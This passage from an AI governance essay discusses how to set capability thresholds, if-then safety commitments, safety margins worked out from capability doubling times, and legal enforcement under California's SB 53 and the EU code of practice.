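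Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend settling disputes about a threshold before testing begins, which guards against the temptation to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight. They want thresholds to be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to a particular threat, and clear enough for experts to agree whether a model has exceeded them.

### If-then commitments and safety margins

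Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on safety policies built from if-then commitments. He says they were meant mainly to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, and that they did not have to be unbreakable to do so. A company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself associated with safety.

Such a commitment does not need a natural break. Its condition only has to be met before the danger arrives, and the response it requires has to be something the developer can do. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's promise to make its models resist misuse for chemical and biological weapons worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable, which gave many departments a reason to cooperate. He thinks the goals for later levels had the opposite effect, because staff could see no way to reach them in time.

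A safety margin allows for uncertainty about where danger begins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and Gekker and colleagues advise testing for abilities both at the critical level and somewhat below it. The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve and how long the response takes. Suppose that danger begins at a time horizon of 350 working hours and that the horizon doubles every three and a half months.

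| Time needed to prepare safeguards | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 193 hours |
| 6 months | 107 hours |
| 12 months | 33 hours |
| 24 months | 3 hours |

If safeguards take more than two years to prepare, as Clymer and colleagues think most safeguards for automated research do, the developer should have started preparing them when the horizon was under three hours. It would need to start even earlier if its tests were further apart or the 350-hour figure were less certain.

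The margin is no less arbitrary than the original line, but a developer that begins preparing safeguards at 100 hours when 120 would have been early enough loses only a little time and money. A developer that has to stop all training at 100 hours loses far more, and will argue much harder about the number. Developers therefore have less reason to dispute any one number if the first line requires only inexpensive preparation and later lines require stricter measures, though they will still have some reason to dispute the last.

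Law can help hold a company to a line it has set for itself by penalizing violations. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fines make breaking a promise more expensive, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this, because companies that sign it must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria.
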